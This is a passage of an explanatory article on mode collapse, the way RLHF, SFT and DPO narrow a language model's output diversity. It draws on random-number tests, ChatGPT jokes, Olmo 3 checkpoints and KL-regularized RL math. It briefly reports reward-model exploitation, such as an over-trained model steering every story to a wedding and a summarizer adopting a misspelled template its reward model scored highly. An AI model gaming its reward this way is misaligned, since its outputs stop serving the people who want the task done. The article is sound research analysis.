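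On Janus's original prompt, the model with RLHF did not fixate on 97. The researchers' charts show text-davinci-002 collapsing on both prompts they took from Janus. When they added two prompts that imitated a computer printing a random number, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. On a further prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random", the base model had the lowest entropy of the three. They conceded that this result was weak, because text-davinci-002 mostly didn't reply to that prompt with a number.

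They also tested one of Janus's fiction examples, a story told by a lawyer hired to represent Google's LaMDA chatbot. Text-davinci-002 had repeatedly made the narrator walk out almost immediately. In the follow-up, davinci did much the same, with someone leaving in six of its ten continuations. The researchers had set the temperature to 0.3, which favours the most likely continuation, but the result still suggests that Janus was too quick to attribute this ending to fine-tuning.

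The researchers suggested that the KL penalty might explain why text-davinci-003 did better. The penalty keeps a model near its starting point, which also limits how far its entropy can fall, and ordinary SFT usually has no such term. They acknowledged that this mathematical limit might be too loose to matter in practice. They also noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published after they wrote the post, showed lower entropy after RLHF on some tasks. They concluded only that they knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause *more* mode collapse than other fine-tuning.

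Branwen was not persuaded. He had just spent a few hours generating waka, a short Japanese poem, and had not got a single usable one from text-davinci-003, whereas text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and even switched forms. He thought the follow-up was measuring the wrong thing, because a model can have many options for the next word and still produce much the same text every time. The entropy of a single token would not reveal this. Branwen proposed measuring longer passages or comparing the embeddings of whole answers. The follow-up's author replied that they had tried OpenAI's embeddings and given up because similar answers were placed far apart.

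Branwen is probably right about the measurement, because next-token entropy would miss the kind of sameness found in the Olmo 3 stories. But his objection doesn't make Janus's original claim right, because the model without reinforcement learning was more repetitive on the random numbers, where a single token is nearly the whole answer.

### Wedding parties and stock jokes

Branwen gave an example of a collapse that token entropy might miss, in a model that had certainly been trained with reinforcement learning. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, had told Janus about the model. OpenAI had accidentally trained a GPT model for too long against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model's story ended up at a wedding party. The story usually got there plausibly, but at least once the model inserted a section break and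 started an unrelated story about a wedding.

Christiano thought the scorer probably classified weddings as positive with more confidence than any other happy event. A wedding would then earn the highest score however the story began. This could happen without any rater wanting more weddings, so the case supports the view that optimization can make an outcome nearly certain even if it scores only slightly higher than the alternatives. However, the anecdote is second-hand, OpenAI had only tried prompts from a fiction dataset, and the training had gone much further than a developer would intend.

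*Mysteries of mode collapse* also describes a case in which the scores did come from human feedback. OpenAI had deliberately over-trained a summarising model against a reward model built from people's judgements of summaries. The over-trained model used one template to summarise almost every post, including misspellings such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise". Raters presumably didn't like the misspellings, so the training had exploited errors in the reward model.

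ChatGPT's jokes show how repetitive a released product could be. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, collected 1,008 jokes from it between January and March 2023, using ten differently worded requests and starting a new conversation each time. After they grouped different wordings of the same pun, 25 jokes accounted for 917 of the 1,008, or 91%. The most common, which appeared 140 times, was about a scarecrow who won an award because he was "outstanding in his field". The top four made up about half of the total.

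All 25 were existing jokes that Jentzsch and Kersting could easily find online. ChatGPT sometimes produced something newer when they named a subject, but the results were often not funny. Branwen explained the repetition in much the same way as the rhymes, arguing that a model that can't detect the sounds that puns depend on does best to repeat a few it has learned are jokes. That may be right, but Jentzsch and Kersting had no base model to compare with. The same puns appear many times on the web, so a base model might have favoured some of these 25 too.

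### Sharpening or a learned taste

Christiano proposed that fine-tuning largely teaches a model to stick to the answers it already rated most likely. If a base model assigns a claim an 80% chance of being true, it might answer "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. A user would rather it said "probably" every time. A model that learns to do this on factual questions may also do it when writing stories or picking random numbers, where variety is harmless or even the goal. On this account, training makes the base model's most likely answer even more likely, even if nobody preferred that particular answer.

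Sharpening should preserve the order of the answers, so the base model's most likely answer should still be the most likely after tuning. In the simplest version, fine-tuning raises every token's probability to some power k and rescales the results, and sampling at a temperature of k would undo it exactly. A learned taste can instead promote an answer to which the base model gave a low probability, and changing the temperature wouldn't make the base model's top answer the most likely again.

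Janus's results count against the simplest version, since higher temperatures didn't restore variety and text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers looked unrelated to the base model's, except that both ranked 42 highly. Christiano had acknowledged that the real effect was somewhat more sophisticated than scaling everything up. One possibility is that training sharpens whole answers rather than single tokens. Suppose a base model gives one stock reply 20% of the time, and begins with "Yes" 40% of the time but then continues in a hundred equally likely ways. Each of those replies has only a 0.4% chance, so the stock reply is the most likely complete answer even though "Yes" is the more likely first word. Sharpening whole answers would make the stock reply more likely, and raising the temperature token by token would not exactly reverse that.

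That complication mostly disappears with random numbers, because the answers are short. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) calculated the exact probability of each number, rather than estimating it from samples, for 15 open models and their base versions. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, all 15 tuned models spread their answers less evenly than their base models, but only three kept their base model's favourite number. The base version of Google's gemma-3-4b gave 17 slightly less than an equal share of the probability, while the tuned version gave it 99.96%. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B preferred 17, but the tuned version chose 15 more than 99% of the time.

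The broader patterns are a mixture of the two. Base models already tended to avoid the lowest and highest numbers in the range, and tuned models almost never chose them, which looks like sharpening. But base models did not avoid multiples of ten. With a range of 1 to 100, they chose these numbers 92% as often as they would if every number were equally likely, while tuned models almost never chose them. Ansari concludes that tuning strengthened the tendency to avoid extremes and created the tendency to avoid multiples of ten. People may think that 37 looks more random than 40, so the new tendency could have come from example answers or ratings.

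The comparison isn't perfect, because the base models were given two worked examples and the tuned models were given a chat request with the start of the answer filled in. When a base model gives different answers about equally often, a change of prompt could alter which answer is most common. The different prompts seem unlikely to explain a jump from an equal share to near-certainty on their own, but a stricter test would give both versions the same prompt.

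Such a test would also need a checkpoint from each stage of training. West and Potts had some of these for Llama 3.1 in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. When they asked for a single random number, the base model's answers were closest to truly random, followed by those of the version with only SFT and then those of the other tuned versions. When they asked for a sequence of numbers, the base model most often repeated a number three times, as a truly random source did, while every tuned version most often had no repeats. A stronger preference for one number should produce more repeats. Avoiding them looks more like a learned idea of what randomness should look like, although sharpening could also have exaggerated a slight tendency to avoid repeats already in the base model.

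## Which training stage removes variety: the Olmo 3 checkpoints

Many early studies, like Mohammadi's, compared a base model with a finished assistant, so they cannot show which stage removed the variety. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts also had models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, where a predictable player loses. The post-trained models became almost fully predictable in some positions, and models that did better on common benchmarks tended to do worse at these games and the other tasks that call for unpredictability. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) reports that alignment also reduces the diversity of models' concepts. To find the stage responsible, researchers need checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training.

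Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared checkpoints from before and after RLHF. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries to produce a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning. For each of 500 posts, they drew sixteen summaries from each model. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. A third measure, based on whether the summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference.

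Part of this experiment helps separate the effect of the raters' taste from that of the optimization. Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model without reinforcement learning, by drawing sixteen summaries from the SFT model and keeping the one with the highest score. When they took one summary per post, the summaries chosen this way were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the SFT model's, while the RLHF model's were slightly more alike. A GPT-4 judge also rated the chosen summaries above the RLHF model's. Selecting with the same reward model gave better summaries without making summaries of different posts more alike, which suggests that reinforcement learning itself reduced variety. But picking the best of sixteen is fairly mild selection, and they did not report how varied this method's summaries of a single post would be.

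The researchers at Conjecture suggested that the KL penalty might protect variety. When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the model performed worse, as expected, but its summaries of a given post also became less varied.

They found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF on general instructions, and suspected that their measures worked badly on long answers. Another possible reason is that the SFT model for this task was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model. If those answers lacked variety, the SFT model's answers would have lacked it too, even before RLHF.

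Kirk and colleagues did not measure the diversity of the base model, so their results can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured diversity at every step of a similar pipeline. Like Branwen, they distinguished the model's uncertainty about the next token from the variety of its finished answers, and they found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* attributes the loss of variety to SFT, during which models became more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Later reinforcement learning did not reverse this decline.

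### Three training lines from one base model

These studies used different models, tasks and training data, and any of those differences could explain why their results differ on which stage removes variety. Karouzos and colleagues reduced this problem by using Olmo 3, whose developers released the training data and a checkpoint from every stage. The team tested thirteen checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each, including the base model and twelve others from three lines of training.

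The Think line produces a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The DPO stage then used about 200,000 pairs of answers, and RLVR followed with no KL penalty.

The Instruct line produces a model that answers directly. Its developers started from the Think model after its SFT stage, not from the base model, and put it through the same three stages. The 2.2 million SFT examples for Instruct came from more sources, including several versions of GPT, and had no reasoning text. Its DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs, some of them judged by a GPT model.

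The third line, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Its six versions differ in which tasks were rewarded (mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture) and in how long they were trained.

Karouzos and colleagues gave these models fifteen tasks, including summarization, programming, arithmetic, questions about contested values and one set of story prompts. They used up to about 800 prompts per task and sampled sixteen answers to each prompt. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, not the reasoning. The table shows how much semantic diversity each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the fifteen tasks.

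| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all of the loss in variety came at SFT, before any training on comparisons. DPO had less variety left to remove, and it also removed a smaller share of it, about a tenth. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, or 37%, which is proportionally about as large as the loss at SFT. The Olmo results therefore do not show that preference tuning is harmless.

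Instruct's SFT stage increased diversity on average. It started from a checkpoint that had already lost 62%, and the loss after the stage was 38%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery mainly to the wider range of sources, but they acknowledge that retraining an already narrow model may have its own effects. A clean comparison would need a model trained on the Instruct examples directly from the base, which they didn't have.

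The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, DPO made the Instruct model's answers more varied, and reinforcement learning then removed an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity. On two tasks, Instruct's answers were less varied than Think's after SFT, even though Instruct had broader data.

The reinforcement learning in these lines used verifiable rewards rather than human ratings, so the 93% that RL-Zero kept isn't direct evidence about RLHF. The DPO stages don't test raters' tastes well either, because their pairs came largely from models. Some of the Think pairs follow a recipe called delta learning, which pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model. People's tastes could still have entered indirectly, as with example answers written by chatbots. But if DPO narrows a model on pairs like these, narrowing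 doesn't require a new group of raters.

### What happened to the stories

The only creative writing task among the fifteen used story prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts and stories from Reddit. "Effective answers" in the next table is the Vendi score, which is at most 16 here. The win rate is how often a judge preferred a checkpoint's story to the base model's.

| Checkpoint | Effective answers | Distance in meaning | Variety of wording | Win rate against base |
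|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.9 | 0.540 | 0.23 | |
| Think after SFT | 2.9 | 0.240 | 0.73 | 96.8% |
| Think after DPO | 2.6 | 0.205 | 0.83 | 98.0% |
| Think, final | 2.6 | 0.199 | 0.80 | 97.3% |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.2 | 0.276 | 0.72 | 93.1% |
| Instruct after DPO | 2.8 | 0.225 | 0.80 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final | 2.6 | 0.202 | 0.79 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero, six versions | 6.7 to 7.0 | 0.52 to 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.40 | 49% to 55% |

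Stories lost most of their variety during SFT. In the Think line, SFT removed 56% of the base model's semantic diversity, DPO another 6% and reinforcement learning 1%. Instruct's broader examples recovered only about an eighth of what Think's SFT had removed, much less than on some other tasks. Both lines ended with about 2.6 effective answers. That score depends on how similar the stories are overall, so it doesn't mean the models could produce only two or three plots.

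The wording became more varied at the same stage, possibly because base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures and Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every model. The low temperature also made the base model's stories somewhat more alike. At its recommended settings, the base model had 7.9 effective answers, so the comparison slightly understates the loss.

GPT-4.1 mini judged the stories, with no human readers, and Karouzos and colleagues treat its verdicts only as supplementary evidence. Even if the verdicts are right, the win rate reaches 97% after SFT and has almost no room to rise, so we can't tell from it whether DPO made the stories better, worse or merely more alike. It would be more useful to have human readers compare the SFT and DPO stories directly.

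RL-Zero's stories were as varied as the base model's, but the judge rated them no higher. RL-Zero's training didn't reward stories, so little in it would have changed how the model wrote them. Training that did reward stories might make them much less varied. Diversity across all the tasks depended on the kind of training; 88% remained after reinforcement learning on code and 99% after training on instructions.

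Sixteen stories can also be alike in ways that these measures don't capture. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examines two features of stories, the emotional arc and the type of opening. Both became less varied even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. A method can therefore appear to work when diversity is measured by wording or embeddings, even though readers would still recognise the same kind of story.

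### Whether the answer format is to blame

A trained model might still be capable of varied answers but produce similar ones because of its reply format. Karouzos and colleagues tested one part of the format by giving the Think models an empty reasoning section, so that they had to answer immediately. The final model's stories became only slightly more varied, with the distance rising from 0.199 to 0.245, still far below the base model's 0.540.

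They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and that turning off the reasoning doesn't restore diversity on any task. Their figures for summaries don't fit such a broad conclusion. With the reasoning off, the distance between summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Quality also fell, with the judge preferring only 12.5% of the summaries to a reference summary, down from 38%. Some of the recovered variety may therefore have come from bad summaries, but turning off the reasoning clearly affected how alike the summaries were.

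The format also includes the chat template, the fixed text that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that these markers considerably restricted what models wrote in tasks such as story completion, and that answers remained alike even at high temperatures. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning but did not report a test without the template. Part of the loss of variety they attribute to SFT could therefore depend on the markers, which the model learns during SFT to associate with a narrow range of replies.

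### How much of the lost variety was worth keeping

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the apparent loss of variety comes from removing the irrelevant or unhelpful text that base models often produce, which makes the remaining answers more alike. They also argue that a trained model may combine in one long answer what a base model would spread over several. For example, a base model might answer a disputed question with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, while the trained model explains both sides every time. The trained model's answers are more uniform, but each user sees more of the disagreement. "Overton pluralism" means covering the range of reasonable views in a single answer.

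Controlling for quality can change a diversity score substantially. If a base model answers an arithmetic problem sixteen times and gets it right eight times, only 28 of the 120 pairs of answers consist of two right answers. If two right answers are 0.1 apart and every other pair is 0.3 apart, the average distance is about 0.25. If training then makes all sixteen answers right, the average drops to 0.1. Diversity falls by about 60%, although the right answers are no more alike than before.

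Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with answers that a program could check. They measured the average distance between all sixteen answers and between only the correct ones. On GSM8K, the distance between all answers fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for the final Think model, and the distance between correct answers fell from 0.135 to 0.050. The correct answers also became more alike, so quality control can't explain the whole loss of variety.

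The share of the loss that came from narrowing among correct answers depended heavily on the task. Karouzos and colleagues attribute about 83% of the loss to this narrowing on a test of following instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two sets of programming problems. They conclude that people who see the loss as harmful and those who see it as quality control are both partly right. The exact shares depend on the method of calculation, since the average distances for GSM8K would put its share nearer 70%.

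Even on mathematics, losing variety made it less useful to ask the model the same question repeatedly. When Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of the base model's sixteen answers to each GSM8K problem, its accuracy rose from 56% to about 80%. Doing the same with the final Think model raised its accuracy by less than half a percentage point, from a much higher starting point of about 93%.

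The split is hard to apply to a goldfish poem because no program can check whether a poem is correct. Losing the base model's lists of poetry assignments is plainly quality control. But if the judge of quality likes rhyme, unrhymed poems will count as failures, and the loss of free verse will also look like quality control. Judgements of quality would then depend on the same taste that researchers are trying to test.

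Lake, Choi and Durrett's point about longer answers doesn't apply well to poems either. Although a single answer can present both sides of an argument, a poem can't represent all the other poems the model might have written.

A more workable test would discard only the answers that almost everyone would reject, such as incoherent text or replies that ignore the prompt, and measure the variety of the rest. Such a test could favour post-training, because Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which the high-quality answers of preference-tuned models were more varied than those of other models. They did not run this test on stories. The base model's stories fared very badly with the judge, which suggests that many were poor. The fall from 6.9 effective answers to 2.6 therefore probably overstates how much useful variety the training removed, though nobody has measured by how much.

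### Learning variety from the examples

If the Think model narrowed because two models wrote all its examples, SFT on more varied examples should cause less narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues favour this explanation, although they did not vary the number of sources alone. Schaffelder and Gatt provide more direct support in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, where they found that fine-tuning models on machine-written data from diverse sources could reduce the narrowing.

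This could also help reconcile the Olmo results with the earlier summarising experiment, in which RLHF removed so much diversity. The SFT examples in that experiment were Reddit summaries written by many different people. The SFT model had probably kept much of that variety, which left more for RLHF to remove. The Think model, by contrast, had lost most of its variety before preference tuning began.

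Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, went further and argued that SFT has no built-in tendency to reduce a model's variety. They compared models with people instead of with base models. They used the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, which is C(p) = Σ p(a)², where p(a) is the probability of answer a. Their ratio R divides this chance for the model by the same chance for people. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices as people.

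If people split evenly between two survey answers, two people picked at random agree half the time. If a model gives one of the answers 90% of the time, two of its responses match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so R is 0.82 / 0.5 = 1.64. A model can also be too varied. If people split 70 to 30, two of them agree 58% of the time, and if a model splits 60 to 40, two of its responses match only 52% of the time, so R is about 0.9.

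An imperfectly trained model can be more or less varied than people. Skobelev and colleagues show that the expected difference between the model's chance of a match and the human one is the variance between training runs, plus Σ b(a)², plus 2 Σ p(a)b(a), where p(a) is the human probability of answer a and b(a) is the model's average error in that probability over many runs. The first two terms are never negative, so they can only raise the model's chance of a match. The third is negative when the errors move probability away from popular answers, and it can outweigh the other two. In the example of 70 and 30, the errors are −0.1 and +0.1. With no variance between runs, the second term is 0.02 and the third is −0.08. Their sum is −0.06, the difference between the model's 52% chance of a match and the human 58%.

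They also prove that the size of this difference is at most √KL(p‖q), where p is the human distribution, q is the model's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly q fits p. If the divergence is 0.01, the two chances of a match can differ by at most 0.1. So a model that learns the human distribution closely enough must become about as varied as people are.

Skobelev and colleagues tested this with four instruction-tuned models, two from Google and two from Alibaba. Before fine-tuning, three of the four were too uniform on questions from three large social surveys, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' solutions were more varied than the human solutions they were compared with. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the survey ratios close to 1 for all four models and moved the programming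 ratios towards 1 from above and below.

The models were small, and survey answers and short programs are much simpler than stories. The result also depends on having many human answers to the same kind of question, while SFT examples typically include only one answer to each request. Still, the result makes it hard to blame SFT as a method for Olmo 3's loss of variety. SFT teaches a model to match its examples, so examples from two similar models would teach it to be about as narrow as they are. A proper test for poetry would fine-tune one copy of a base model on poems by many people and another on the same number of poems by two chatbots.

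The human level of variety is also a better target than the base model's for some purposes. A company simulating survey respondents with a model wants the answers to vary as much as people's do, and extra variety would make the simulation less accurate. It is less clear that users want stories to vary as much as those people write on Reddit.

### Defaults and requests for something else

The Olmo experiments measured what the models wrote when not asked for anything unusual. A model could have a narrow default and still write a very different story on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) calls a narrow default "default collapse" and distinguishes it from a loss of steerability, where the model no longer follows instructions to take another approach. ChatGPT had both problems with rhyme.

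Dierking and colleagues tested whether training could cause both. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six differences, they trained a separate copy of each model towards each side. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

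All three methods produced both problems. With SFT, the models soon chose the side they had been trained towards on nearly all new questions, including those on topics absent from the training. As training continued, they also got worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. A weaker KL penalty made this worse under DPO and RLHF. When the models answered in their own words, their ability to argue for the other side lasted longer but eventually declined.

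The training was deliberately one-sided, far more so than a normal assistant's. The results show that SFT, DPO and RLHF can all make a model hard to redirect, but not how often this happens in released products. The training also concerned values, and a model might respond differently to training on literary form.

Dierking and colleagues then investigated why the models failed to follow the instruction. They showed a model both answers and asked which one expressed a given view. In most cases where the model had failed, it also failed to identify the matching answer, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures. Training further on these identification questions alone restored much of the steerability and left the default mostly unchanged. If the same holds for poetry, a developer could teach a model to write free verse on request without changing what it writes when a user just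 asks for a poem.

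## What the training objective asks for: a model told to answer 1 or 2

Dierking and colleagues deliberately narrowed their models with one-sided training data. Preference tuning could narrow a model unintentionally if the quantity it maximises is highest when the model gives the same kind of answer nearly every time. Researchers can check this with algebra, because the standard objective has an exact best solution, and then test whether real training reaches that solution.

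### The best solution

Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y to a request, and π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives it. The reference is usually the model as it stood after SFT. R(y) is the reward for the answer. RLHF adjusts the model to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence between the two models.

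To find the maximum, rewrite R(y) as β ln e^(R(y)/β) and combine the two sums:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β))]

The terms π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, ζ, turns them into probabilities:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) / ζ

The objective is then β ln ζ minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best solution.

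*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula, which several research groups had already published, to examine what happens to variety. The formula multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. The smaller β is, the faster the factor grows. At a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.1 higher, that answer becomes more than 10^43 times as probable as the other. DPO has the same best solution.

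### From 60% of raters to 98% of poems

The formula needs rewards, but raters only make choices. Developers usually convert one into the other with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a rater choosing answer A over answer B is

e^(R(A)) / (e^(R(A)) + e^(R(B)))

The odds of A winning are therefore e raised to the gap between the two rewards, so the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose, for simplicity, that all rhymed goldfish poems have one reward and all free-verse ones another, and that raters choose the rhymed poem 60 times in 100. The odds are then 1.5, and the gap is ln 1.5, or 0.405.

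At β = 0.1, the best solution multiplies the reference model's odds of rhyme by e^(0.405/0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the reference model writes each kind half the time, the odds become about 58 to 1, and 98% of the trained model's poems rhyme. If the reference model rhymes only 20% of the time, its odds of 1 to 4 become about 14 to 1, and 94% of the trained model's poems rhyme, even though four raters in ten preferred free verse.

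The next table gives the share of rhymed poems in the best solution for other choice rates, when the reference model writes both kinds equally often.

| Raters who choose rhyme | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Two papers give the general results behind this arithmetic. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the trained model matches the raters' preferences when β is 1 and the reference model has no preference of its own. With no penalty, a 51% majority is enough to make the model always give the majority's answer. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that, for two answers, the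 optimal probability of each is proportional to its reference probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who choose it. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100.

So the reward model still reflects the 40% who like free verse. Their share determines the size of the reward gap, and at β = 1 the formula would make 40% of the poems free verse. Free verse almost disappears at the next step, when training maximises the reward with a weak penalty. If OpenAI's raters did prefer rhyme, as Branwen supposed, a slight preference could have been enough to make most of the poems rhyme. The same arithmetic would magnify any other slight preference, such as one for familiar text.

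The 98% covers all rhymed poems, so it doesn't mean that the model writes one poem over and over. Two rhymed poems with equal scores keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. In practice their scores would differ a little, and a small β would magnify those differences too.

Slocum and colleagues somewhat overstate the effect when they argue that a model trained this way would pick one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if people had no strong preference between them. Training keeps the reference model's ratio between the two words if people are evenly split, and at β = 0.1 a word that 51% of people prefer is chosen only 60% of the time. The model would pick one word nearly all the time only if β were smaller or the preference were stronger.

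The numbers in the table also depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward and β by ten leaves the best solution unchanged, but if a developer rescales only the rewards before training, the effect is the same as choosing a different β. A β of 0.1 therefore has the effects in the table only if the rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but its proof, which uses the same formula, shows only that no answer the reference model can give ever falls to a probability of exactly zero. With an 80% majority and a β of 0.1, the other answer would appear about once in a million replies, so users would not notice that it was still possible.

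Making the penalty stronger doesn't always add variety either. If the reference model rhymes 20% of the time and raters choose rhyme 60% of the time, the reward favours rhyme while the penalty favours free verse. The model writes equal amounts of each when β equals 0.405 divided by ln 4, or about 0.29. With a larger β most poems are free verse, and with a smaller one most of them rhyme. GX-Chen and colleagues see β as controlling whether the model favours answers that score higher or answers that the reference model already favours, and an even mixture may occur only near one value. This might partly explain why Kirk and colleagues got less varied summaries of a given post when they strengthened the penalty. It can't be the whole explanation, because a strong enough penalty should bring back the variety of the SFT model, which was more varied than the RLHF model.

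It is also not obvious that a model *should* match the raters' shares. Xiao and colleagues want this only for requests where the answer depends on opinion or taste. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in a dataset they used, and that much of this is probably random error. Where the disagreement is random error, favouring the majority improves the answers, as taking a vote would. But the training treats errors, such as a careless rating of a sum, the same way as real differences in taste, such as a liking for free verse.

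### Equal rewards for 1 and 2

In the 60-to-40 example, the model's output narrows because one kind of poem scores higher. GX-Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when two answers score exactly the same. This is close to the test missing from Mohammadi's example of two chatbot names.

The researchers asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and answer in a fixed format. A program gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. No rater was involved, so raters' tastes could not affect the result. The researchers repeated the training with several random seeds and with values of β from 0.001 to 0.03.

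Most runs learned the format and earned nearly the full reward. With ordinary training, all but one run ended up always giving the same number, usually 1, which the model had favoured before training. A model that always answers 1 has failed to do what the prompt asked, even though each answer is correct on its own.

They tried two forms of the KL penalty. The usual form averages over the answers that the model in training writes. The other averages over the answers that the reference model writes, and many researchers expect it to protect variety because it heavily penalizes the model in training for dropping any answer the reference model would write. On this task, both forms led to collapse.

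The formula for the best solution does not predict this. When two answers have the same reward, the factor e^(R/β) is the same for both and cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. If the reference model outputs 1 twice as often as 2, the best solution does too, whatever the value of β. Training to this solution would remove the badly formatted answers without changing the ratio of 1s to 2s.

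GX-Chen and colleagues stress that training with equal rewards never makes the rarer answer relatively more common. A strong habit from SFT will therefore survive preference tuning if the rewards are equal. That alone could explain some of the runs, if the model already answered 1 almost every time before this training. But it can't explain the runs that settled on 2, because the best solution keeps the initially favoured number ahead. In those runs, something in training must have pushed the model away from the best solution.

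### How the training process adds to the narrowing

A plausible cause is that reinforcement learning learns only from answers the model actually writes. An answer that comes up more often gets more chances to be rewarded, which makes it come up more often still. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put this into an equation. They considered a simplified model that chooses directly among a few outcomes, with training that moves in very small, exact steps to raise the average reward. If p_i is the probability of outcome i, and a_i is the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average, then

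d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

The left side is the rate at which outcome i gains on outcome j. Each advantage on the right is multiplied by the outcome's probability, so training changes two outcomes with equal rewards by different amounts if their probabilities differ.

Suppose that at the start 40% of the model's answers are 1, 20% are 2, and 40% are badly formatted. The average reward is 0.6, so the reward for either number is 0.4 above average. The push on 1 is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the push on 2 is half that. The gap between them widens, which makes the next pushes more unequal. If we solve the equation for this case, we find that by the time 99% of answers have the right format, 1 makes up 89% of those correctly formatted answers, compared with two thirds at the start.

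The push also weakens as training succeeds. Once nearly every answer earns the full reward, the average is close to 1 and neither number's reward is much above it. Many training methods estimate the average from a small batch of answers, and if every answer in the batch is correct, each one's estimated advantage is exactly zero. From then on, the balance between the numbers changes mainly by chance. For example, a batch with one badly formatted answer and an unusual number of 2s would push the model towards 2. If a number becomes so rare that it stops appearing in the batches, the model no longer gets any reward for it. Chance, especially early in training, probably explains why a few runs settled on the number that was less likely at the start.

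Sinha and colleagues go too far when they argue that collapse is inevitable for any objective based on expected reward, with or without a KL penalty. Their equation describes only the effect of the reward. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model, and with exact, unlimited training it would restore the two-to-one balance. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the penalty opposes the collapse.

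In the 1-or-2 experiment, the penalty for moving away from the reference model was tiny. If the reference model answers 1 twice as often as 2, a model that never answers 2 has a penalty β ln 1.5 higher than one that keeps the same balance. At a β of 0.03 this is about 0.012, while the reward for a correct answer is 1. The penalty is also usually estimated from the model's own answers, so once the model has stopped answering 2, the estimate contains very little information about that missing answer.

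### One score for one answer

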